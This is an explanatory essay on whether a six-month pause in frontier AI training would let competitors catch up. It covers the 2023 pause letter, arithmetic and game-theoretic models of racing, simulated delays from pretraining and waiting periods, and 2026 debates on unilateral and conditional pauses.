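# Whether a six-month pause in frontier AI would let competitors gain ground, and how the race to ship shapes beta testing

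## The six-month pause proposal and the claim that pausing means falling behind

Frontier AI models are those at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce text and code. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Prominent figures in the industry replied that whoever stopped would fall behind, and some of them said China would benefit. The same worry about rivals also bears on how long a developer tests a finished model before putting it on sale.

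The industry's public position has since changed. In September 2026 the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Two months earlier, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had written in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. So people who would like to slow down now also raise the 2023 objection that pausing means falling behind.

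### The letter and what came of it

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked for a pause only in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, and outside experts would audit compliance.

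During the pause, products already on the market could stay there, and most AI research could continue. Nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that only a very small group of developers could train a model more powerful than GPT-4. To decide which future models would count as more powerful, it suggested using the total amount of computation in a training run, which most researchers accept as a fair proxy for the power of the resulting model, and pausing runs above some threshold. It conceded that the wider reforms the institute wanted would take longer than six months.

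Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the pause letter by 29 March, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture, Emad Mostaque and Connor Leahy. By September it had more than 30,000 signatories, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

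*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) found that almost none of the early signatories it covered had signed with much hope that the labs would stop. Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people, a sample they acknowledge is small and self-selected. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought a pause unlikely partly because the companies did not trust one another to do the same. Another signatory, Peter Reiner, hoped that the letter would at least give cover to companies that wanted to be careful. *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) reports that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in September that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make the subject respectable. Some of the letter's supporters thus agreed with their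 opponents that competition kept any one company from stopping.

No lab announced a stop. By July, Musk had launched his own AI company, xAI (Fortune, 2023). After six months the work was "still charging ahead", according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, and after a year the institute's executive director wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up (Aguirre, 2024). However, OpenAI was not training GPT-5 in April 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the letter at an event at MIT, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). The leading developer may therefore have spent part of those six months without a successor to GPT-4 in training. But it did so on its own schedule, with no commitment or outside check, whereas the signatories wanted a public and verifiable halt. Since nobody carried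 out such a pause, the events of 2023 cannot settle whether a developer that pauses loses ground.

### Two predictions

The best-known objection came from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who opposed the pause in training "because it will simply benefit China", as Prakash reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause* (2023). In the same interview, Schmidt said that concerns about the technology might be understated, and he warned of a race to the bottom in which companies "rush to release without knowing what we're doing".

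Others made the point about companies as much as countries. When Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was asked why he could not email his engineers and tell them to stop, he answered, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He saw no effective way to pause without involving governments (Mollman (2023), in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*). The inventor Ray Kurzweil called the pause a coordination problem because those who agree to it may fall far behind "corporations or nations that disagree" (Kurzweil (2023), in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*). Bill Gates worried about what "bad guys" could do with the technology (Bove (2023), in *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research*).

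The argument that pausing means falling behind is older than the letter proposing the pause. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The argument is useful to companies facing regulation, so it deserves close scrutiny, but that is little reason to think it false.

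The organisers answered in their FAQ that six months is "not long enough" for others to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system that might prove uncontrollable. They offered no measurement of the lead. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) made a better-supported case that June in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*. Chinese researchers they had spoken with put Chinese language models at least two or three years behind the best American ones. They argued that Chinese labs relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting research published abroad, so a slowdown among the leading labs would probably slow them too. Hardware was another constraint, since 17 of the Chinese models they examined used chips from the American firm NVIDIA and only three used Chinese-made ones.

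The two sides were partly arguing about different proposals. The signatories wanted every key developer to stop together, while Schmidt and Kurzweil described something closer to a unilateral pause, in which one company or country stops whatever the others do. A conditional pause, which ends if rivals do not join or begins only when they do, lies between the two. If every capable developer stopped training, none of them could use the time to train a stronger model, so the objection holds only to the extent that somebody stays out or cheats.

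"Benefit" and "catch up" are also different standards, and a little arithmetic makes the difference plain. Let the lead, L, be the number of months a follower (a developer whose best model is behind the frontier) needs to reach the capability the leader has now. Let P be the length of the pause in months, and r the follower's speed during it as a fraction of its normal speed. When the leader starts again, the remaining lead is roughly

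L − rP.

If the lead is 24 months, the low end of the 2023 estimate, a follower who keeps full speed through a six-month pause ends it 18 months behind. That fits both Schmidt's prediction that followers would gain ground and the organisers' prediction that they would not catch up. If the follower drops to half speed because there is less new work to copy, it ends the pause 21 months behind. If the lead was only four months, a follower at full speed comes out about two months in front. This calculation is crude, because a leader that halts training can keep doing research and may restart with better methods, and a follower may speed up if it sees an opening. Still, the outcome depends on the size of the lead and the follower's speed during the pause, and neither Schmidt nor the organisers gave figures for these.

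### What counts as ground

So far "ground" has meant model capability, or how well one developer's best model performs against another's. Companies and governments also care about two other things, and having the better model doesn't guarantee either.

For a company, the more immediate concern is market share. Baidu, the Chinese search company, launched its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023. Its chief executive, Robin Li, admitted at the launch that the product was not perfect but said Baidu was releasing it "because the market demands it." Investors were disappointed and Baidu lost $3 billion in market value, Prakash reported, though the company kept improving the product. A lab that keeps its technical lead while its product is off the market still risks losing customers to competitors.

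In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told a US Senate committee that a country's long-run economic strength depends heavily on diffusion, the spread of a technology through ordinary firms, and that assessments focused on who invents something first can mislead. He sorted the indicators of the Global Innovation Index, a widely used ranking of countries, into innovation and diffusion. China's average rank on innovation was 13.8, close to 11.9 for the United States, but its average rank on diffusion was 47.2, compared with 26.9 for the United States. Ding concluded that claims that American regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water". However, he limited the argument to economic competition and allowed that being first may matter more for military power and prestige.

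These measures can also diverge over time. *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future* (Campbell, 2026) describes China as betting on scale, speed and adoption by January 2026, while the United States chased breakthroughs. An Anthropic paper on how the rivalry might stand in 2028 described democracies as holding a substantial lead in computing power, with Chinese labs "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. If Chinese models are that close, the comfortable margin of 2023 no longer applies to capability, whatever the position in chips or adoption. A country that paused training for six months could then lose its position as the developer of the best model, with much less effect on its economy.

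### From pretraining to full release

How much ground a developer would lose in a pause also depends on which activity stops. Developers begin work on a frontier model with research, including small trial runs that help them choose the design and data. The next step is pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across a vast collection of writing and code. A program uses the errors from each batch to adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. A large run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The 2023 signatories mainly had this step in mind.

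A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. In post-training, it learns from examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task many times and a human or automatic grader rewards the better attempts. Developers have shifted more of their computing into post-training since 2023, so a pause on new pretraining runs alone would miss more of the progress now than it would have then.

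Testing overlaps with the later stages of training. Staff and outside evaluators measure what the model can do and try to provoke harmful behaviour, and the developer adjusts the model or adds safeguards. Selected customers or researchers may then get limited access. In a beta release, the developer gives outside users a version before full release to find faults that appear in real use. AI companies often prefer the label "preview" for a model that people can use but the company has not declared finished. General availability is full release, with the support and stability expected of a finished product. Developers do not always follow this order, and some models stay in preview while customers depend on them.

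The steps between training a model and releasing it can take as long as the pause the signatories wanted. According to Business Insider, Altman said at the MIT event that OpenAI released GPT-4 more than six months after it finished training the model, partly because it was studying the model's safety. But competition pressures companies to shorten these steps. Struckman and Kupiec recount that after ChatGPT's success, Google turned its attention to AI projects and set up a fast-track review to get products out sooner.

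A pause in training alone would leave the current product on sale. Customers would notice nothing until the next model would otherwise have been released, which on GPT-4's timetable is at least half a year after training ends. A pause in research would affect later products, because it would delay methods that nobody has yet used in one. The organisers' precedent was a pause in research, in which biologists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA and then, at the 1975 Asilomar conference, agreed on rules for resuming them.

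If a lab pauses only its releases, its private capability can keep growing, while buyers who want the new model have to wait or go elsewhere. In the week the letter came out, an American advocacy group, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy, asked the Federal Trade Commission to pause new GPT releases, as the Future of Life Institute noted. China's government already required approval for chatbots, and Aguirre cited this to Axios as proof that a state can slow releases if it wants to. Holding a model back also prevents trailing labs from training their own models on its outputs, a technique called distillation, and from downloading its parameters if it is an open-weight model.

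Whether a six-month pause would let competitors gain ground depends on facts that the debate of 2023 mostly assumed. One is the length of the lead, since six months is longer than a four-month lead but only a sixth of a three-year one. Another is how fast followers advance while the leader waits, which depends partly on how much of their progress comes from copying the leader's work. The effect on market share depends on whether buyers wait for a better or safer model or sign with whoever has one on sale, and whether they come back afterwards.

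## What models of a race predict when the leader stops

In the simplest model, a developer with a lead of L months that pauses for P months ends with a lead of L − rP, where r is the follower's speed during the pause as a fraction of its usual speed. If the follower keeps full speed during a six-month pause, a seven-month lead shrinks to one month, and a four-month lead becomes a two-month deficit. If the follower drops to half speed, the same leads shrink to four months and one month. The leader stays ahead whenever r is less than L/P, so a developer four months ahead can pause for six months and stay ahead only if the follower slows to less than two-thirds of its usual speed.

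The subtraction treats r as fixed, but r can change during the pause as the follower runs out of things to copy. It also depends on whether the follower decides to race harder or slow down too, and game theorists have modeled those decisions.

### How fast a follower moves when there is less to copy

A follower usually advances faster than it could through its own research alone, because it can train its models on the leader's outputs, adopt methods the leader has published or failed to protect, and skip approaches the leader tried and dropped. Once the leader stops, it no longer produces new material for the follower to use.

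AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published *How to pace the US frontier* a week after the employees' letter of July 2026. The group estimated the raw American lead over China at about four to eight months, but thought China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Dividing the lead by the catch-up time gives an average r between one-third and two-thirds. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, also argues that the American lead is larger than it looks, because Chinese developers are "drafting" behind American ones. These are informed guesses, and nobody has observed a follower's progress during a real halt.

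An average over a year also hides when the follower slows down. On the day the leader stops, a follower seven months behind still has seven months of the leader's work to copy, so it slows only as that backlog runs out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how countries could verify restraint in AI, separates the follower's own research from diffusion, which it ties to a share of the gap between the two sides. The last column of the table uses a simple calculation along those lines to give the follower's position after a six-month halt, next to the results for a constant speed. The calculation assumes that half of the follower's normal pace comes from its own research and half from copying, and that the gains from copying shrink in proportion to the gap.

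| Lead before the halt | Lead after it, follower at full speed | Follower at half speed throughout | Follower at half speed plus copying that tapers off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1 month | 4 months | about 2 months |
| 4 months | −2 months | 1 month | roughly level |

For the first few months after the leader stops, a follower that copies half of what it knows behaves much like one that copies nothing. The follower's reliance on copying protects the lead only later, when a six-month pause may be mostly over. *Agreements Have a Clock* does confirm the broader point that a follower relying little on diffusion erases a lead faster.

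Copying also can't take a follower past the leader. If the leader stops training but keeps selling its latest model, rivals can keep distilling that model until theirs are about as good, but they need their own research to pull ahead. The leader therefore has less to fear from an imitator than from a rival with strong researchers and plenty of chips, even if both are equally far behind today.

Two other effects favour the leader. American companies' security is currently too weak to stop a determined state from stealing their models and methods, according to the AI Futures Project, so China might obtain a very capable American system soon after its developer does. A company that spent a pause improving its security could conceivably hold a larger lead at the capability levels that matter most. The leader may also recover some of the lost time after the pause. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes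 for overhang*, a restriction on training compute leads to rapid progress afterwards if and only if somebody suddenly reverses or evades the restriction and progress can largely return to where it would have been. If the leader makes up a share q of the progress it missed, its final lead is L − (r − q)P. A company that paused for six months with a four-month lead over a full-speed follower would then end up one month ahead if it recovered half of the missed progress, and two months behind if it recovered none.

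### *Racing to the Precipice*

A leader might refuse to slow down even when it could do so and stay ahead, which the arithmetic above doesn't explain. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that decision. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so each unit of safety cancels one unit of capability. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

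A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own, under three assumptions about what the teams know.

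Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, its own included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut has only made its own AI more dangerous, at a cost of ε. Teams stop cutting where gain and loss balance:

s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

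More teams and more enmity between them both lower safety. A higher µ, which means skill matters more, raises safety because skill then determines who wins most races and teams gain little by cutting corners. When µ is close to zero, skill hardly matters, and in the only equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. More capable teams therefore tend to be more careful. The most capable team always wins, so the winner is reckless only when every team is weak.

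If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters, and the leader chooses

s = Δ/e, up to 1.

The formula comes from comparing the runner-up's two options. To overtake a leader with safety level s and lead Δ, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, and the runner-up does better by holding back as long as the leader's safety is no higher than that. The leader can therefore use its lead to be safer, up to a level of Δ when enmity is maximal (e = 1) and 2Δ when e = 0.5. The limit rises as enmity falls because a runner-up that only mildly dislikes losing would rather see a careful rival succeed than win recklessly.

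The formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The ranking of the other two columns can change. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when everything is public. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it lowers the risk when capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%.

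For a lab weighing a pause, the most useful result is that it can be cautious roughly in proportion to its lead, and more so if its rivals would not see its victory as a disaster. A company might therefore behave quite differently with a two-month lead than with a two-year lead. But the teams in the model choose how cautious to be only once, and never see what happens next. No team stops, watches its rivals and starts again. The model also leaves out time for safety research to make a later attempt less dangerous, which was the purpose of the pause that the 2023 signatories wanted.

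### Models in which the leader can stop and restart

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose between a moratorium and racing. The paper gives a moratorium a safety level of 1 and assumes a level of 0.85 for racing. The frontrunner's chance of winning depends on its advantage Δ and on the technological uncertainty σ. Racing against a rival that has paused multiplies the racer's odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − 0.85)/σ and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.7.

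At σ = 0.15, B equals 1. Pausing alone would then cut a country's chance of winning from 50% to 27% if it had been level with its rival, or from 88% to 73% if it had been the frontrunner. At σ = 0.6, when luck counts for more, a country level with its rival would fall only to 44%. The loser of a safe race receives 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If W is small, second place in a safe race is nearly as good as first, so a country has little reason to accept extra danger for better odds. Schmidt's prediction that a pause would "benefit China" is broadly consistent with this model, since a country that pauses alone becomes less likely to win, but whether that loss should concern the country depends on W, which is unknown.

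Haste can also harm only the developer that hurries. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a repeated game in which two companies choose each round between a safe step, which moves them forward 1 unit at a cost, and an unsafe step, which moves them forward 1.5 units. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and the leader at the end takes the prize. Over nine rounds, a company that always plays safe falls 4.5 units behind one that never does. Unsafe steps give a higher payoff in every round, but each adds to the company's own risk of a setback, so a cautious company can still win. That possibility is missing from the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which one team's disaster harms every team.

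Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, treat pauses most directly. In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). A safety threshold, which might represent alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g, slower than racing. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

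They compare two patterns of behaviour. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, the follower races until it draws level, and the leader may run some distance above the threshold before it pauses and lets safety or its rival catch up. Once the firms are level at the threshold, they move forward together at speed g. Which pattern can last depends on the risk of disaster. If that risk is a constant λ above the threshold, the results are:

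- When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- When λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both patterns are equilibria.
- When λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower limit is what each firm would earn if both raced, because a firm can guarantee itself at least that much by racing forever. A firm that does so sets the frontier by itself, so it faces the same danger as if both raced. No agreement can hold if it gives a firm less than this limit.

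The middle region most resembles the argument over the 2023 letter. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, in which risk rises with distance above the safety threshold. The overall effect on a racing firm equals that of a constant risk of 0.9, between the limits of 0.5 and 1. The leader begins slightly ahead and exactly on the threshold. If it slows to the pace of safety, the follower catches up, and if the follower then slows too, both stay safe for good and are better off than if they had raced. If the follower instead keeps racing whatever happens, the leader gets a short safe interval, loses its lead and has to start racing again. In that case, slowing down earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 for racing at once. The difference is only 1.5%, but a self-interested leader would still refuse to slow down.

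Pichai's question about what happens "if others aren't doing that" is therefore reasonable even when every firm would prefer a joint slowdown, because whether a firm slows down depends on what it expects its rival to do. Those expectations matter less above the upper limit, where the danger is so great that a leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, enmity always adds danger. In the newer model, however, a larger β lowers the limit at which pacing becomes possible if the risk is constant, because when each firm's progress mostly cancels the other's profits, racing together brings both little extra money for the same danger. Racing may remain an equilibrium too, so fierce competition does not produce restraint by itself.

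The models also disagree about how firms can use information about their rivals. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to cases where firms see a rival's new capability only after a fixed deployment lag. A firm that secretly breaks away can then build a bigger lead before anyone reacts, so at intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. The teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can use knowledge of a rival only to calculate how much safety to give up. Firms that watch each other for years can use it to respond to cheating. This second model seems closer to a real pause, because companies can observe releases, hire each other's staff and change course. *Agreements Have a Clock* includes the same problem for countries, with one delay before anyone detects a secret advance and another before the response takes effect. A long lead helps in that model because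 the cheater has to erase it first.

A more questionable assumption in Fudenberg and Koh is that safety improves at a fixed speed whatever the firms do, so a pause always brings safety closer. If researchers need more capable models to learn how to control such models, the speed of safety progress, g, would fall when development stopped, and the leader would gain less safety for the ground it lost. Faster safety progress favours pacing in the model, so anything that slows it weakens the case for pacing. The model also has just two firms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed, which agrees with most of what Armstrong and colleagues found about extra teams. Restraint is presumably harder with half a dozen serious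 developers than with two.

### Simulated delays

The models above predict when a developer would want to slow down, but they give little indication of how much progress it would lose from a particular kind of pause. That loss depends heavily on which activity stops. In late 2026 Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported on 1 December that the AI Futures Project's simulations implied that, with research continuing, the delay moved the arrival of dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thought the true figure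 was slightly higher.

Even so, that is about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. The company would recover nearly all of the lost time, and q in the formula would be around 0.94.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models, according to the text quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei proposed an industry-wide rule of 60 to 90 days. Lifland gave delays for two milestones: a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates AI research, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar jobs. A day later, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's takeoff model to estimate the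 delay to superintelligence, which lies beyond both milestones. The table shows both sets of results.

| Waiting period, kept up throughout | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60–90 days) | about 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

A two-week wait loses several times more progress than a six-week delay in pretraining because of how the model represents research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes progress as coming from more computing power and better software. Better software comes from experiments, and their pace depends on the chips available, the people and AI systems writing the code, and "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments and learning from them. As AI systems get better at coding and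 then at taste, they speed up the work that produces their successors.

Postponing one pretraining run barely affects the work that leads to a company's later advances. Researchers keep testing ideas, current AI systems keep helping them, and the chips reserved for the run can do other work. When the run begins, it benefits from six more weeks of improvements.

A waiting period interferes with that process every time a better model appears. Suppose each new model lets a company do research 25% faster than the previous one. During a 14-day wait to use the new model, the company does work that would have taken 11.2 days with the new model, so it loses 2.8 days. Over ten such improvements, it loses 28 days. The loss stays modest because, as Gould and Bostock point out, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The faster progress gets, the further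 behind that older model falls in the same 14 days. The AI Futures Project noted earlier in the year that such limits have the largest effects when takeoff, the stage in which AI drives its own improvement, is fast.

Taking away computing power has a much larger effect in the group's estimates. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggested that companies limit capabilities research to 15% of their computing power from January 2027, and roughly estimated that this would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Such research takes 64% in an illustrative breakdown of a company's computing. They argue that slowing development requires reducing one of its inputs or making companies use them less efficiently. A six-week delay in pretraining barely does either if the chips and researchers stay busy.

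These estimates are uncertain. The two- and four-week figures are medians of wide distributions. The calculation for a 60- to 90-day wait begins in January 2027 and applies the wait to every incremental improvement, which Lifland says is generous. A company that applied it only to major new models, and used smaller upgrades in its research immediately, would lose less time. Gould and Bostock's estimates aren't an independent check, because they come from the same underlying model.

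That model's builders acknowledge that only some of its parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Between April and December 2025, the group moved its median date for full automation of coding roughly three to five years later, mostly because it improved how the model represents the automation of research. The group calls its modelling of the step from skill at AI research to general ability "very rough", which affects the later milestones most. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, called it the best existing model of its subject but trusted it less on the speed of takeoff than on when takeoff would begin. The delays in the table depend heavily on that speed, so the ranking of the two measures is probably more reliable than the number of weeks, at least if AI systems become the main force behind research.

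That condition could fail. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that improvements in algorithms depend on computing power for experiments. Under that assumption, halving the growth of computing power also halves growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The paper concedes that the assumption is contestable and that it rules out an explosion driven by software alone. But if it is right, keeping the newest model out of research for two weeks would barely slow progress, since the chips would go on running experiments. A pretraining delay could then matter more than a waiting period, particularly if the chips stood idle. It could also matter more if progress came in large steps that each required a new pretraining run, because a six-week delay might then postpone the next step by nearly six weeks.

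These are delays to a developer's own progress, and how much ground it loses depends on what its rivals do in the meantime. Suppose one company with a four-month lead adopted the 60-to-90-day wait and its nearest follower did not slow down. On Lifland's medians, the company would still be about two months ahead when it reached the Superhuman AI Researcher. When it reached the Top-Expert-Dominating AI, it would be between two weeks ahead and a month behind. A one-month gap at that stage is also likely to mean a larger difference in capability than it does today, so a small deficit could be hard to make up. On the same figures, six weeks without pretraining would have shortened the company's lead by less than a week.

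## Pausing alone, conditionally or together

In the autumn of 2026, people who agreed that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe argued in public about what a developer should do when it can't count on its rivals to stop. Some said a worried company should stop at once, whatever its rivals did. Others wanted it to keep its lead so that it could pause later, when the danger was greatest. Meanwhile, the heads of several leading companies began calling for the whole industry to slow down.

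### Arguments against stopping alone

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, coined the name SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", in his essay *Against SURA*. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition. Alexander describes SURA's supporters as believing that a company worried about AI must stop building it even if its rivals carry on, that worried employees should resign even from safety jobs, and that a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if no other country does. He says they have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

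Alexander's first choice is a pause that everybody joins, governments included, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander calls a global pause Plan A and everything else Plan C. He thinks Plan A probably won't happen, and expects a large share of the good outcomes to come from Plan C. Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology to verify that everyone complies. Plan C needs companies that take alignment seriously, but SURA would have those companies stop and their most worried staff leave.

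A little algebra shows what this argument depends on. Let p be the chance of a global pause, a the chance of a good outcome if there is one, and c the chance of a good outcome if there isn't. The overall chance of a good outcome is

pa + (1 − p)c.

If a unilateral stop raises p by x and lowers c by y, it does more good than harm when

x(a − c) > (1 − p − x)y.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 10%, a is 90% and c is 50%, and that one company's stop would raise the chance of a global pause to 15%. The stop is then worthwhile only if it lowers c by less than about 2.4 percentage points. If c is instead 10%, the stop is worthwhile as long as it lowers c by less than about 4.7 points, which is nearly half of c. So people who think alignment is close to hopeless under competition have good reason to find SURA attractive, and Alexander lists that belief among the assumptions SURA needs.

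Mowshowitz mostly disputes the signs of x and y. Alexander thinks SURA would damage Plan C and even make a global pause less likely, which would make x negative and leave no reason to stop. Mowshowitz accepts that extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C, but he expects reasonable ones to help it on balance. He also agrees that much of the hope lies outside a global pause, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. Nobody has measured either effect. If a famous lab stopped, it could alarm politicians into acting, or it could just remove the most careful developer from the race.

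Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that if the leading AI companies paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He says companies can reduce risk through steps such as monitoring training more closely or waiting whenever a situation looks dangerous, but to do so they need some market power and a lead over at least the trailing companies. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he thinks a pause now would waste a lead that will be more useful later. He compares it to OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, which he calls rather silly in hindsight. The AI start-up Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it.

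The claim that a smaller lead reduces caution agrees with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the leader's level of safety rises with its lead. It is less obvious that an early pause wastes the lead. Suppose the leader would build a dangerously capable system in 24 months, and its nearest follower would do so eight months later. A three-month pause today would change the dates as follows.

| | Leader builds it | Follower builds it | Gap |
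|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | month 24 | month 32 | 8 months |
| Pause, follower at full speed | month 27 | month 32 | 5 months |
| Pause, follower at half speed | month 27 | month 33.5 | 6.5 months |

If the follower keeps working at full speed, it reaches the dangerous system on the same date as it would have without the pause. The pause only moves three months from after the system first exists to before it exists. Decker is right if researchers learn more about safety in a month with that system than in a month without it, which is plausible because they could study it directly. But the months after the system exists are more dangerous. Somebody could steal it, or it could do harm inside the company, and the company would have to choose to stop with a rival only months behind. If the follower slows down during the pause, the world also gains time overall, which Decker's account leaves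 out.

A company that saves its pause for later also has to recognise the right moment. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this skill risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step in development is. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, treats it as separate from both progress in safety and the ability to hold development back. The GPT-2 episode suggests that developers can warn of danger too early, but it doesn't show that they will warn of it in time. Decker also argues that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved, and that any pause would therefore be permanent. If so, a company that paused late would also have no clear sign that it was safe to resume, and its only clear prompt to do so would be that a rival was about to overtake it.

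### A pause that ends if nobody follows

A day after Mowshowitz, Irving (2026) replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In the version Irving defends, a frontier lab announces that it has stopped capability research, including all its frontier training runs and possibly its smaller experiments. The lab defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. It then works with other companies and countries to strengthen that definition. Staff move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the lab resumes training.

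The length of the trial limits how much ground the company can lose. If a lab with a four-month lead stopped for six weeks while its follower continued at full speed, it would still be about two and a half months ahead, and its product teams would have kept improving what it sells. The loss is also small in Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, where the leader whose rival refused to slow down lost only 1.5% by trying. Alexander's objection to a permanent stop is much weaker against a trial, because the lab can go back to Plan C with a shorter lead if the trial fails.

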